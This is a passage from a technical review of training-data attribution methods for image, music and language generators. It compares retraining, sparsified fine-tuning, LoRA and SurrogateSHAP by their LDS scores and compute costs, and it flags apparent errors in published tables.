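LoRA is better for predicting models trained on about 12 of the celebrities, and sparsified fine-tuning is better for subsets of 25 or more.

A method that needs far less compute, because it trains no models on subsets, nearly matches sparsified fine-tuning on this dataset. It scores each celebrity by the highest similarity between generated faces and that person's photographs, computed on the compressed images that the model works with. Its LDS is 9.5%, 21.7% and 24.8%. The method is unreliable, because the pixel version of the same score has an LDS of −32% on CIFAR-20 at $\alpha$ = 0.5. It is also the best of more than a dozen baselines, so part of its success may be chance. Still, its performance means that the CelebA-HQ results are little evidence for the value of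 running hundreds of substitute models.

The case for a substitute is stronger on ArtBench, where 1,000 subsets take about 55 units of compute with fine-tuning and 54 with sparsified fine-tuning. Either gives an LDS close to or above that of 1,000 retrained subsets, for about one eighteenth of the compute. The paper's tables give no score for retraining at 54 units, although Lin and colleagues plot results at budgets of 10 to 50. Retraining is hardly competitive at 54 units, because the ordinary regression would have only 54 measurements and one constraint for 258 unknown scores, too few for a unique solution.

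But we can learn little about pruning from ArtBench, where it saves almost no time. Comparing fine-tuning and sparsified fine-tuning at equal compute is therefore almost the same as comparing them at equal numbers of subsets.

### Small budgets and small test subsets

On CIFAR-20, sparsified fine-tuning does badly with few subsets. With 100 subsets, which take 19 units of compute, its LDS is 8.5%, −5.4% and −11.4% at the three sizes, and randomly ordered scores could do as well. LoRA with 100 subsets takes slightly more compute, 24 units, and reaches 12.0%, 29.9% and 24.6%.

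It is unclear whether this weakness would recur. CelebA-HQ has more than twice as many unknown scores, yet sparsified fine-tuning did much better there with 100 subsets. That suggests the CIFAR-20 result came from an unlucky draw of subsets or from an error specific to that experiment, such as a constant shift from pruning. Repeating the estimate with several independent draws of 100 subsets would show which. Ten draws at 19 units each would take less compute than retraining 200 models.

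LoRA's good results at $\alpha$ = 0.25 are less likely to be luck because they occur on two datasets. With 500 subsets, LoRA beats sparsified fine-tuning by 61.6% to 51.2% on CIFAR-20 and by 31.1% to 10.1% on CelebA-HQ. At equal compute, the CIFAR-20 lead disappears, as LoRA reaches 51.6% with 400 subsets, using 95 units of compute. The CelebA-HQ lead remains, because LoRA reaches 26.2% with even 300 subsets, using 40 units.

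LoRA's results with more subsets also suggest a systematic error. On CIFAR-20, its LDS at $\alpha$ = 0.25 rises from 12.0% with 100 subsets to 61.6% with 500. Over the same range, its LDS at $\alpha$ = 0.5 rises from 29.9% to 41.4%, then falls to 30.9%. More subsets reduce sampling error, so the attribution scores seem to be converging to values that predict results for small subsets of classes better than for larger ones.

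A possible explanation is that an adapter reproduces retraining well on small subsets but poorly on large ones, since KernelSHAP samples both. If the full model's weights preserve most of what it learned from one or two missing classes, LoRA would produce similar properties for all the large subsets, and its scores would mainly reflect the small ones. But plain fine-tuning starts from the same weights and has the opposite pattern on CIFAR-20, with its worst LDS at $\alpha$ = 0.25, so the explanation would have to involve something specific to low-rank updates. Comparing the LoRA and retrained properties for the same subsets, separately at each subset size, could test this.

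The small test subsets may also be unusual. The early draft noted that sparsified fine-tuning did worse at $\alpha$ = 0.25 and suggested that models trained on very little data may behave differently, and that contributors may interact in ways that a sum of scores cannot capture. A quarter of CIFAR-20 is 2,500 images, but a quarter of CelebA-HQ is only about 220. A large network can memorise that many faces, and a pruned network may do so less readily. However, retraining-based scores predict the small subsets about as well as the large ones on both datasets, so interactions alone cannot explain the drop to 10.1% on CelebA-HQ.

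### Leave-one-out, Banzhaf and Shapley values

The substitutes' accuracy also depends on which value the analyst wants to estimate. At $\alpha$ = 0.5, the LDS was:

| Dataset | Value | Retraining | Fine-tuning | Sparsified fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-20 | Leave-one-out | 30.7 | −66.1 | 27.4 |
| | Banzhaf | 37.1 | 9.1 | 22.6 |
| | Shapley | 70.6 | 39.6 | 61.5 |
| CelebA-HQ | Leave-one-out | −1.2 | −10.2 | −9.3 |
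| | Banzhaf | 6.8 | −2.8 | 6.8 |
| | Shapley | 28.6 | 13.8 | 26.3 |
| ArtBench | Leave-one-out | 3.7 | −0.8 | 2.8 |
| | Banzhaf | 16.2 | 15.3 | 15.5 |
| | Shapley | 52.3 | 61.4 | 51.6 |

Shapley values have the highest LDS in every column on every dataset. The choice of value can matter more than the choice of substitute. On CIFAR-20, for example, Shapley values from plain fine-tuning have a slightly higher LDS than leave-one-out or Banzhaf values from full retraining at this size.

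These comparisons are not at equal compute, however. A leave-one-out score for each CIFAR-20 class needs only 20 subsets besides the full model. That takes 20 units of compute with retraining and less than 4 with sparsified fine-tuning, not counting the single round of pruning and recovery. The leave-one-out scores from sparsified fine-tuning have an LDS of 29.5%, 27.4% and 19.6% at the three sizes. Shapley values from 100 sparsified subsets take five times as much compute and do much worse. Leave-one-out may therefore be the better choice on CIFAR-20 when compute is very limited, but on CelebA-HQ and ArtBench it is close to useless even with full retraining.

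Several things could explain why leave-one-out predicts so poorly. CIFAR-20 contains five kinds of flower and five kinds of large carnivore, so the remaining classes may partly make up for a missing one, as in the worked example with two flower photographers. Leave-one-out also uses only subsets of 19 classes, while the tests use subsets of 5 to 15. Each score depends on a single small difference between two noisy measurements. Wang, in *Helpful or Harmful Data?*, found a related weakness when attributing language-model predictions to single training examples, where the sign of an example's leave-one-out score was not robust. The sign of its Shapley value was significantly more robust but required more computation.

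None of this accounts for the −66.1% from plain fine-tuning. The LDS is also −55.0% at $\alpha$ = 0.25 and −54.6% at $\alpha$ = 0.75. Randomly ordered scores for 20 classes would have a correlation as far from zero as −0.66 fewer than two times in a thousand. Reversing the sign of every score would give an LDS of 66.1% with about 5 units, better than sparsified fine-tuning's Shapley values achieve with 94 units. This is no use as a method, because only a comparison with retrained models shows that the signs need reversing. But the strong negative correlation means that fine-tuning picked up a real difference between the classes and scored it with the wrong sign.

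Fine-tuning could reverse the leave-one-out scores in the following way, although nobody has tested this. Fine-tuning on 19 classes for 1,000 steps may barely erase the twentieth while improving the other 19. Suppose that the classes with the clearest images add most to the Inception Score and have little room to improve. If the analyst removes one of these, every difficult class still benefits from the extra training, whereas a difficult class that is removed misses that benefit. The model would then score higher after losing a valuable class than after losing a difficult one, so the valuable class would appear to contribute less.

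Sparsified fine-tuning may avoid this problem because the recovery training has already given every class extra steps, or because a smaller network forgets a missing class sooner. If the explanation is right, the same error affects KernelSHAP on its larger subsets, which would help explain why plain fine-tuning also gives worse Shapley values.

With retraining on CIFAR-20, Banzhaf values reach 37.1% at $\alpha$ = 0.5, against 70.6% for the Shapley values. This is also surprising because of how Banzhaf values are defined. They are the coefficients of an ordinary unweighted regression over all subsets. In the worked example, the property averages 12.25 over the four subsets with A and 6 over the four without, and the difference is A's Banzhaf value of 6.25. Most subsets contain about half the contributors, so one would expect exact Banzhaf values to do well at $\alpha$ = 0.5.

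The low LDS probably reflects error in estimating Banzhaf values from a limited number of models more than a problem with the value itself. Models trained on different sets of ten classes may have similar Inception Scores, which would make each class's effect hard to separate from noise. KernelSHAP's very small subsets may produce larger differences in score, so each model provides more information. The sampling method could also matter. If the Banzhaf estimate reused the subsets drawn for KernelSHAP, only about 14 of every 500 would contain exactly ten classes, and a few models would largely determine the result.

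### Removing the top contributors

Lin and colleagues also tested the rankings by retraining without the highest-scoring 40% of contributors. On CIFAR-20, removing the eight classes with the highest Shapley values from sparsified fine-tuning lowered the Inception Score by 23%. According to the early draft, the drop was 9% when classes were ranked by D-TRAK and 15% when they were ranked by similarity under CLIP, a network that converts images into numerical summaries. On CelebA-HQ the advantage was slight, with diversity falling by 8%, compared with 7% for a ranking by gradient similarity. Keeping only the top contributors raised diversity on CelebA-HQ by 20%. The draft's removal results for CIFAR-20 and CelebA-HQ are averages over ten retrained models, which makes them less sensitive to random seeds. These results confirm that the scores identify influential classes on CIFAR-20, but they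 don't show which substitute is best, because the reported comparisons leave out Shapley values from retraining, LoRA and plain fine-tuning.

### Errors in the published tables

Some of the published numbers must be wrong. The clearest case is plain fine-tuning on CIFAR-20, where the entries for 100 to 400 subsets are identical at $\alpha$ = 0.25 and 0.5, including their confidence intervals. In the early draft, the entries for 500 subsets were also identical, at 20.57%. The published version changes the $\alpha$ = 0.5 entry to 39.60%, which agrees with the paper's comparison of Shapley, Banzhaf and leave-one-out values. The researchers probably corrected this entry and left the other four copied ones in place. If so, the true results at $\alpha$ = 0.5 for 100 to 400 subsets are unknown.

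The ArtBench contradiction matters more for judging pruning. In the comparison with other attribution methods, the LDS of 61.44% at $\alpha$ = 0.5 is reported for sparsified fine-tuning. In the comparisons with retraining and among the three values, the same score is reported for plain fine-tuning, and sparsified fine-tuning has 51.61%. Depending on which is correct, pruning either raised or lowered the LDS by about ten points, while saving 2% of the time. Both scores are more than twice the 24.85% of the best low-compute baseline at the same $\alpha$, so Shapley values outperform those baselines in either case.

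The CelebA-HQ results have two problems. First, the Banzhaf results for retraining and sparsified fine-tuning are identical at all three sizes, including the intervals, so at least one set is probably a copy. Second, the plot of LDS against compute has a horizontal axis that runs from 100 to 400 units, but at the reported running times, 500 sparsified subsets take only 48 units, and 400 units would be enough for about 4,190. Unless the plot includes many runs that the tables leave out, its axis uses a different unit from its caption.

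The CelebA-HQ baselines also changed between versions. In the early draft, average gradient similarity had an LDS of 28.0%, 25.9% and 29.2% at $\alpha$ = 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, which was better than sparsified fine-tuning at 0.25 and 0.75 and equal to it at 0.5. In the published version, its scores were −19.4%, −18.3% and −21.3%. The TRAK and D-TRAK results changed too, while the sparsified fine-tuning results stayed the same. The researchers may have fixed a mistake in the gradient calculations, but the reversal makes the CelebA-HQ comparison harder to trust.

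The conference page for Lin and colleagues' paper shows no correction. The CIFAR-20 advantage over plain fine-tuning holds despite these problems, because it also appears at $\alpha$ = 0.75 and in the 500-subset results. Resolving the ArtBench question requires either the original measurements or a new experiment. Lu and colleagues later tested sparsified fine-tuning on that dataset again.

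## A later test: sparsified fine-tuning against a method with no training

The new ArtBench results came from the laboratory that devised sparsified fine-tuning. Lu and colleagues compared sparsified fine-tuning with their new method, SurrogateSHAP, which does no training for each subset and takes all its images from the finished model. SurrogateSHAP had the better LDS in nearly every comparison. However, the two methods differ in how they turn estimates of a subset's property into scores, as well as in how they make those estimates, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of fine-tuning.

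### Prompting instead of training

SurrogateSHAP needs a model that generates images from a label or a text prompt. The CIFAR-20 model in these experiments takes a class label, the ArtBench prompts name an artist, and the Fashion-Product prompts name a brand. To estimate the property for a subset of contributors, the analyst uses the finished model to generate images from those contributors' labels, then computes the property on those images.

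A model retrained on a subset of only roses, tulips and buses, for example, would generate only those three classes. The finished model, trained on all 20 classes, does the same when those three are the only ones requested. The two sets of images differ only if removing the other 17 classes from the training data changes how the model draws these three.

The method therefore assumes stability, meaning that when the retrained and finished models are given the same noise and prompt, their images differ by at most a small amount $\varepsilon$ on average, measured on the features that determine the property. It also assumes that the property changes by at most $L$ per unit shift in the features of a whole batch. The error on any subset is then at most $L\varepsilon$. The proof pairs the images that the two models make from the same noise and prompt. Since the pairs are close on average, the two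 batches are close, and so are their properties. By the argument behind Lin and colleagues' Proposition 2, the error in the vector of Shapley values is at most $2\sqrt n\,L\varepsilon$.

This bound does not need a convex loss, and researchers can check its main assumption by retraining a few models and comparing images, but they don't know $\varepsilon$ in advance. It has to be small for every prompt and subset, including subsets of a few hundred images that a retrained model might memorise. The condition on $L$ is also doubtful for FID, because FID is a squared distance and changes faster the further the generated images are from the real ones.

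Lu and colleagues compared the estimates with results from retraining on 100 subsets. The rank correlation was 0.98 for FID and 0.94 for the Inception Score on CIFAR-20, but only 0.59 for the aesthetic score on ArtBench. On Fashion-Product it was 0.50 for diversity and 0.44 for LPIPS, which here measures the perceptual distance between generated and training images.

The near-perfect CIFAR-20 correlations are probably largely due to the number of classes in each subset, which the LDS holds fixed. In a separate retraining test, removing the eight classes that SurrogateSHAP ranked highest raised the FID by 59%, and removing the eight it ranked lowest raised it by 54%, so the number of classes removed mattered much more than which ones.

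### A tree model in place of KernelSHAP

The second half of SurrogateSHAP replaces KernelSHAP's linear regression with gradient-boosted decision trees. The analyst still draws subsets with KernelSHAP's probabilities, but fits the trees to the results. Each tree checks a few yes-or-no conditions, such as whether artist A is in the subset and then whether artist B is, and outputs a number. Boosting adds hundreds of small trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. TreeSHAP then computes the exact Shapley values of the fitted trees without going through every subset.

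Trees can represent interactions, such as a flower photographer who adds little when another is already present. KernelSHAP cannot, and this makes its scores depend on which subsets the analyst happens to draw. In the invented example of two flower suppliers and one lorry supplier, suppose the analyst measures only some of the six middle subsets:

| Subsets used | A's score | B's score | C's score |
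|---|---|---|---|
| Only the three single contributors | 7.33 | 5.33 | 2.33 |
| Only the three pairs | 4.67 | 2.67 | 7.67 |
| All six | 6 | 4 | 5 |

C moves from last place to first even though the measurements contain no noise. A model that learns the interactions can reduce this error if the sampled subsets reveal enough of them.

Lu and colleagues tested the estimators on artificial functions of ten contributors, where they could compute the true Shapley values. With strong interactions and 512 draws, the relative error was 0.085 for KernelSHAP and 0.010 for the trees. With no interactions, KernelSHAP was essentially exact and far more accurate than the trees. KernelSHAP's error should keep falling as draws increase, because a regression over all subsets returns the exact Shapley values and the remaining error comes from sampling. Lu and colleagues instead say that the error levels off,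 and attribute this to KernelSHAP's linear assumption. The test also favors any method that learns interactions, because 512 draws can cover a good part of the 1,024 subsets of ten contributors, while several hundred draws cover less than 0.1% of the subsets of CIFAR-20.

On the real datasets, each kind of model predicted the estimated property of subsets left out of the fit. Compared with a linear model, the trees reduced the squared error by 77% for FID, 78% for the Inception Score, 64% for the aesthetic score, 40% for diversity and 21% for LPIPS. Interactions are therefore substantial, at least in the properties estimated by prompting. On FID, a small neural network had about a third less error than the trees.

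The trees have a drawback if the scores determine payments, because TreeSHAP's scores add up to the gain that the trees predict, which can differ slightly from the measured gain. In the artificial tests, the two differed by less than 0.006.

### Results at equal numbers of subsets

Both methods used the same number of subsets, between 600 and 800 depending on the dataset. For sparsified fine-tuning, Lu and colleagues kept KernelSHAP and reused Lin and colleagues' code for it. They also included leave-one-out scores. Each cell gives the LDS in percent at $\alpha$ = 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75:

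| Property | Leave-one-out | Sparsified fine-tuning | SurrogateSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-20, Inception Score | 68.5 / 48.3 / 50.9 | 57.7 / 40.0 / 44.8 | 78.9 / 79.7 / 57.4 |
| CIFAR-20, FID | −13.4 / 34.8 / 34.3 | −2.0 / −14.1 / 5.4 | 43.1 / 51.2 / 23.6 |
| ArtBench, aesthetic score | 9.8 / −0.2 / 4.4 | 15.3 / 18.9 / 19.4 | 52.3 / 44.1 / 33.1 |
| Fashion-Product, diversity | −14.4 / −3.9 / 14.6 | 4.3 / 20.3 / −2.2 | 28.0 / 32.4 / 31.4 |
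| Fashion-Product, LPIPS | −2.4 / −1.5 / −5.6 | 18.6 / 18.6 / −10.4 | 17.4 / 42.6 / 18.5 |

SurrogateSHAP beats sparsified fine-tuning in 14 of the 15 comparisons. The exception is LPIPS at $\alpha$ = 0.25, where the entry for sparsified fine-tuning is identical to the one at 0.5, including its confidence interval, so it is probably a copy.

The FID scores from sparsified fine-tuning are no better than random. With only 20 contributors, an LDS of −14.1% is not evidence that the ranking is reversed. ArtBench has 258 artists, so chance is a less likely explanation for its LDS of 15% to 19%, and the scores there reflect some information about the artists.

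Leave-one-out does better than sparsified fine-tuning on the Inception Score at all three sizes, and it needs less compute. It takes 20 retraining units, while even 600 subsets of sparsified fine-tuning take about 70 at the reported running times. An analyst with a model like this one and 20 contributors would have done better to retrain 20 times. This doesn't hold for the larger datasets, where leave-one-out needs 258 or 100 retrained models and its scores are mostly close to useless.

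Tests that removed the top-ranked contributors and retrained the model give SurrogateSHAP some further support. Removing the two CIFAR-20 classes it ranked highest lowered the Inception Score by 27%, compared with 22% for the two ranked highest by leave-one-out. On Fashion-Product, removing its top 10% of brands lowered diversity by 17%, but removing its top 20% lowered it by less than 1%, so the ranking of brands does not look reliable. The reported results do not include sparsified fine-tuning.

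SurrogateSHAP also traced a bias in a model that generates skin-lesion images and was trained on images from ten hospitals. In the generated images, one classifier's predictions of the patient's sex had a correlation of 0.21 with another classifier's predictions of melanoma. The scores, estimated from 100 subsets, pointed to one hospital, where many of the images contained hair. Retraining without that hospital's images brought the correlation close to zero.

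### Results at equal compute

SurrogateSHAP is also cheaper per subset, so comparing equal numbers of subsets understates its advantage. The average times in minutes were:

| Dataset | Retraining | Sparsified fine-tuning | SurrogateSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-20 | 234.4 | 27.4 | 10.7 |
| ArtBench | 128.8 | 14.2 | 10.9 |
| Fashion-Product | 105.2 | 54.3 | 35.2 |

Lu and colleagues report that SurrogateSHAP is 23.4, 12.8 and 2.9 times as fast as retraining, but the ratios calculated from these running times are 21.9, 11.8 and 3.0. SurrogateSHAP is 2.6 times as fast as sparsified fine-tuning on CIFAR-20, 1.3 times as fast on ArtBench and 1.5 times as fast on Fashion-Product.

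They also plotted the LDS against compute for FID on CIFAR-20 and for the aesthetic score on ArtBench. SurrogateSHAP had the highest LDS at every budget they tested. At 10 retraining units, its LDS for FID was 41.2%, while the LDS for both retraining and sparsified fine-tuning was below zero.

Ten units is a very small budget for the other two methods. It allows ten retrained models, which are too few to determine 20 scores, or about 85 subsets of sparsified fine-tuning. Lin and colleagues had already found that 100 such subsets gave useless scores on CIFAR-20. The same budget covers about 219 subsets of SurrogateSHAP. But a shortage of subsets cannot fully explain the poor scores from sparsified fine-tuning, because its LDS for FID was still −14.1% with several hundred.

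SurrogateSHAP could take much less time than reported. The same finished model generates the images for every subset, so the analyst could generate one large pool of images for each label and reuse it. For CIFAR-20, generating 20 pools of 10,240 images each would take about 214 minutes, slightly less than one retraining unit. After that, the analyst would only need to draw images from the pools and compute the property for each new subset. Lu and colleagues seem to have generated new images each time, since they report 10.7 minutes per subset. With reuse, an unrepresentative pool for one label would affect every subset containing that label, but larger pools would reduce this error.

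### Cheaper subsets or a better estimator

SurrogateSHAP's advantage has three possible sources: less compute per subset, more accurate estimates of each property, and the trees. When both methods use the same number of subsets, only the last two can contribute.

The trees clearly matter. When Lu and colleagues applied KernelSHAP to the same properties estimated by prompting, changing only the estimator, the LDS was well below that of the trees. A result from another field also suggests that changing the estimator alone can improve attribution. In *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution*, Zhang (2026) attributes a model's performance to the tasks it was trained on. Replacing a linear model of the results with a nonlinear one raised the correlation with true leave-one-out effects by 25%.

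It is harder to tell how much the more accurate estimates contribute. On CIFAR-20, prompting had about half the error of sparsified fine-tuning when compared with retraining (0.071 versus 0.150 of the property's range), so its accuracy probably accounts for part of the gain. On Fashion-Product the errors were nearly equal (0.265 versus 0.296), yet SurrogateSHAP's LDS at $\alpha$ = 0.5 was 12 points higher for diversity and 24 points higher for LPIPS. The trees don't clearly explain these gains either, because they improved on the linear model least for these two properties. The error figures also include constant shifts, which barely affect the scores, so the part of sparsified fine-tuning's error that lowers its scores may be smaller or larger than the comparison suggests.

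Fitting the trees to the properties from sparsified fine-tuning would separate the two effects. Lu and colleagues already had several hundred of these properties for each dataset, and fitting the trees takes negligible time compared with producing them. The experiment would be just as quick with Lin and colleagues' 500 retrained models. There seems to be no published result of either kind, so the table above can only compare sparsified fine-tuning plus KernelSHAP with prompting plus trees. The trees might considerably improve the scores from fine-tuning.

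### Why sparsified fine-tuning did worse than before

On the Inception Score, the LDS at $\alpha$ = 0.5 fell from 61.5% in Lin and colleagues' paper to 40.0%. It also fell at 0.75, from 59.2% to 44.8%, but rose at 0.25, from 51.2% to 57.7%. Chance alone can change these scores by about ten points, so the evidence for a real decline is moderate.

If it is real, it could have several causes. The new CIFAR-20 network generates requested classes and started with only 10.4 million parameters, and Lu and colleagues pruned it more heavily than before, to 3.0 million. A network that small may have trouble recovering its quality. The fine-tuning was also shorter relative to the original training, with 1,000 steps after 30,000 steps of training, compared with 1,000 after 20,000 previously.

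Pruning may worsen FID more than it worsens the Inception Score. If pruning makes the images slightly worse for every subset, it raises the FID for each subset but not for $v(D)$, which comes from the unpruned model, and this mismatch adds noise to the attribution scores. Computing $v(D)$ from the pruned model instead would test this explanation without more training on subsets.

On ArtBench, the LDS at $\alpha$ = 0.5 fell from 51.6% (or 61.4%, depending on which of Lin and colleagues' tables is right) to 18.9%. Heavier pruning cannot explain the fall, because both papers prune the adapter by the same amount. The reference models are also of the same kind. Lu and colleagues describe "retraining" on ArtBench as training a new rank-256 adapter, so they did not train all of Stable Diffusion's weights, which was in doubt earlier.

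The property did change. Lin and colleagues used the 90th percentile of 50 aesthetic ratings, and Lu and colleagues used the mean of 150. The new property seems to be harder to attribute, or at least different, because a simple baseline that averages the ratings of each artist's own paintings also fell, from an LDS of 25% in the first paper to 11% in the second. Higher scores were still possible, since SurrogateSHAP reached 44.1%. The tables do not include Shapley values from retraining, which would show how much of the loss came from fine-tuning and how much from KernelSHAP.

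### What prompting cannot attribute

SurrogateSHAP requires each contributor to have their own label, so it doesn't work on the unconditional models that Lin and colleagues studied on CIFAR-20 and CelebA-HQ, which take no prompt. It also can't separate contributors who share a label. Suppose A and B in the flower example both supply images labelled "flower", and the finished model scores 10 on flowers, 4 on lorries and 15 on both. Adding B to a subset that contains A doesn't change the score, because the subset already has the label. A and B each get 5.17 and C gets 4.67, although retraining gives 6, 4 and 5. The method cannot detect that A's photographs were better than B's. Sparsified fine-tuning trains on the actual images, so it has neither limitation.

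The finished model also keeps everything it learned from the contributors outside the subset. If the model learned brushwork from one artist's paintings that improves everybody's pictures, retraining without that artist would make the other pictures worse. Prompting would not show this, so the artist gets too little credit. The stability assumption is, in effect, that such effects are small. The weaker agreement with retraining on ArtBench and Fashion-Product may mean that they are larger there.

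For ArtBench and Fashion-Product, retraining replaces only an adapter, so a high LDS is no evidence about the data used to train Stable Diffusion or FLUX.1. Stable Diffusion may already be able to imitate a famous painter, so naming that painter in the prompt can raise the aesthetic score even if the adapter learned nothing from the paintings in ArtBench.

### Other recent alternatives

SurrogateSHAP seems to be the only recent method tested against sparsified fine-tuning on properties of a whole model. Most others, including GUDA, attribute single images. Mirrored unlearning, the approach in *Training data attribution in diffusion models via mirrored unlearning and noise-consistent skew* (2026), beat existing methods in counterfactual tests on three datasets.

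Other researchers have made single-image attribution faster by distillation, which trains a quick model to imitate a slow method's scores. Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models*, distil an unlearning method into numerical summaries of images, so that influential training images can be found by searching for similar summaries. Liu and colleagues distil their gradient method in a similar way, which keeps most of the accuracy, reduces the computation per image by four to five orders of magnitude and takes milliseconds. Adding up such scores over many images would take little computation, but Lin and colleagues' results with TRAK and D-TRAK show that sums of single-image scores can be poor predictors of model properties.

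A more radical option is to change how the original model is built. *What If This Source Had Never Been Used?* (2026) combines diffusion models so that leaving out a source gives exactly the model that training without it would have produced. An analyst can then obtain the model for any subset without retraining or substitution error, leaving only the compute needed to generate images and the subset-sampling error. But this works only if the developer chose such a design before training. For an ordinary finished model whose contributors have no labels of their own, the analyst still has to retrain or fine-tune.

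## Evidence from music and language models

Almost all the evidence so far comes from image generators. Music and text researchers use the same low-compute procedures, but rarely to replace retraining on a subset of the training data.

What fine-tuning can measure depends on the starting weights. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned a model already trained on every contributor's data, so traces of the removed data could remain. Most of the language-model studies below start from a pretrained model and train it on part of a second, smaller dataset. This is real retraining for the second dataset, because the starting model has not yet learned from it. It does not measure the effect of the pretraining data, because every run keeps what the model learned from that data.

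### LoRA adapters in a music model

Gradient methods such as TRAK give different scores for models trained with different random seeds, so combining several models makes the scores more accurate. Training the models is then the most compute-intensive step. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Ensembles Improve Training Data Attribution*, replaced most of those models with LoRA adapters.

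Their model was a Music Transformer, which generates piano music one event at a time, such as pressing a key, releasing it or pausing. The training data were 5,000 sequences from MAESTRO, a collection of piano performances. The method has three steps:

1. Train one model on all 5,000 sequences for 10 passes.
2. Starting from that model, train three rank-8 adapters for another 10 passes, each on its own random half of the sequences.
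3. Calculate TRAK scores from the gradients of the three adapted models together.

The resulting scores had about the same LDS as scores from five independently trained models. Training time fell by 78.4%, the time to calculate the scores (the serving time) by 60.5%, and the number of stored parameters by 79.6%. With the cost of one independent model as the unit, these savings mean:

| Cost | Five independent models | One model with three adapters |
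|---|---|---|
| Training time | 5 | 1.08 |
| Serving time | 5 | 1.98 |
| Parameters | 5 | 1.02 |

The three adapters add about 2% to the parameters of one model. Serving takes 0.66 units of time per adapted model, which is consistent with LoRA's operation count, which allows a saving of up to a third per gradient calculation.

Here, each adapter is trained on a random half of the music to help make the adapted models differ from one another, not to substitute for retraining. TRAK uses only the gradients of these models. An adapter that kept every trace of the omitted half could therefore still reduce the noise in the combined scores, even though it would be useless as a substitute for retraining.

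In the same paper, Deng and colleagues also made variants of a trained model by switching off random parts of it, with no further training. On the Music Transformer, variants of a single model gave a higher LDS than ten independent models. The benefit of an ensemble therefore does not depend on training its members on subsets.

The study retrained models only to provide the reference for the LDS, using 50 models trained independently on random halves of the data. Training 50 adapters on the same halves and comparing their outputs with those of the retrained models would have tested LoRA as a substitute, but the paper reports no such comparison.

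Later work has taken up the idea only in part. *Daunce* uses LoRA for a similar purpose on language models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a later library from the same group that makes the gradient calculations themselves faster. The library stores a layer's gradient as two smaller factors whenever that takes less computation. On average, it processes 3.2 times as many examples per second as the fastest competing library, and it can handle models of 110 billion parameters on four GPUs.

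In music, Han, Liu and colleagues (2026) returned to full fine-tuning in *Functional Dependency beyond Similarity*. They trained all the transformer weights of two music generators, MusicGen and InspireMusic, on 30,000 ten-second segments, and used three fully fine-tuned models in their TRAK ensemble. To check the scores, they fine-tuned the pretrained model again without the 3,000 highest-scoring segments and compared the result with a model fine-tuned without 3,000 random segments.

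Removing the high-scoring segments always made the generated music less likely under the new model than removing random ones did, but the effects were small. Removing the segments with the highest average TRAK score over all generated pieces lowered the log-likelihood per token by an extra 0.0034 on the smaller MusicGen and 0.0188 on the larger InspireMusic, which makes an average token about 0.3% and 1.9% less probable. Part of the reason may be that the models had already learned to generate music from their pretraining recordings, whose influence the test does not measure.

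### When the reference is itself fine-tuning

Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) say in *DATE-LM* that computing an LDS is infeasible for larger language models because it requires hundreds of retraining runs. Researchers therefore often limit attribution to the fine-tuning data.

Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *Bergson*, did this to validate their open-source attribution library. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on Wikipedia text and scored the training examples for 50 test passages. They then repeated the fine-tuning 400 times to calculate the LDS of four methods:

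| Method | What it uses | LDS |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Derivatives through every step of the fine-tuning run | 98.3% |
| SOURCE | Approximate derivatives from a few checkpoints | 38.7% |
| EK-FAC | Influence functions on the final model | 25.7% |
| TrackStar | Influence functions with compressed gradients | 18.4% |

MAGIC predicted the result of fine-tuning almost perfectly by adding up the effects of individual examples. Interactions between examples must therefore have been small in this experiment, and so must retraining noise, perhaps because the library's training code is deterministic. The other three methods scored low because of their approximations, since MAGIC's result shows that a score close to 100% is possible on this test.

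All 400 runs started from the same GPT-2 weights, so web pages in the pretraining data get no credit, even when they are the main reason the model predicts a test passage well. The ranking of the methods might carry over to pretraining, but MAGIC's 98.3% may not. Pretraining starts from random weights and changes them much more, so a derivative could predict the effect of removing data less accurately. MAGIC also needs the intermediate states of the training run. Only the final weights are available for open models such as Llama and Qwen, and Quirke and colleagues note that practitioners can therefore use MAGIC only on their own fine-tuning of these models.

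If a model is already pretrained, its behavior may depend little even on the fine-tuning data. *Traceprop* (2026) used LoRA to fine-tune Pythia-160M, a 160-million-parameter language model, on a task it could already partly solve. The best attribution method had an LDS of about 7%. The paper's explanation is that the model relies on what it learned in pretraining and barely depends on any single fine-tuning example. This is plausible, but the experiment can't settle it, because the highest achievable LDS, estimated from ten subsets, was 17% plus or minus 32 points.

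One way to strengthen the signal is to fine-tune on facts that the model could not have learned before. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used LoRA to teach a 4-billion-parameter model invented facts, such as a function that always returns the same value. A correct answer to a question about the function must come from the fine-tuning documents, and attribution methods have to find the documents that state each fact. As on ArtBench, LoRA creates the model under study.

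TRAK recovered about 90% of the right documents when each fact had one document, but less than 10% when each had 50. EK-FAC's recovery rate fell from 70% to 45%. But finding the documents that state a fact is a different task from predicting the effect of removing them. If 50 documents teach the same fact, removing one probably changes almost nothing, as with the two nearly identical photographs, but the benchmark still counts that document as a right answer.

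Yu and colleagues traced part of the failure to the training loss. If the model gives the correct token a probability $p$, the gradient of the usual loss, $-\log p$, satisfies

$$\nabla_\theta(-\log p)=(1-p)\,\nabla_\theta\Big(-\log\frac{p}{1-p}\Big)$$

At $p=0.99$, the factor $1-p$ shrinks the gradient to a hundredth of that of the alternative loss on the right, so a fact the model has learned well leaves almost no gradient. The researchers switched to the alternative loss and tested it on another benchmark by removing the top-ranked documents and training again with eight seeds. When the most documents were removed, the drop in accuracy with TRAK's choices rose from 8% to 40%. This result is evidence about the effect of removing data, which the test with invented facts could not provide.

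Quirke and colleagues combined the two kinds of check on a 7-billion-parameter model. They started from Deep Ignorance, which was trained on strongly filtered data, and used LoRA to train it on 130 million tokens, mostly related to biosecurity. Repeating the LoRA training without the 10% of tokens that MAGIC scored highest raised the loss on a biosecurity test by 0.062. Removing random tokens instead raised it by 0.003. Both runs test attribution to the adapter's training data and don't approximate pretraining the full model again.

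LoRA is now common in such tests because it makes larger models practical to use. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) compares 12 methods on models of up to 8 billion parameters, all fine-tuned with LoRA because gradient-based attribution is computationally demanding. It warns that the methods may agree more or less closely when they use parameters other than LoRA's.

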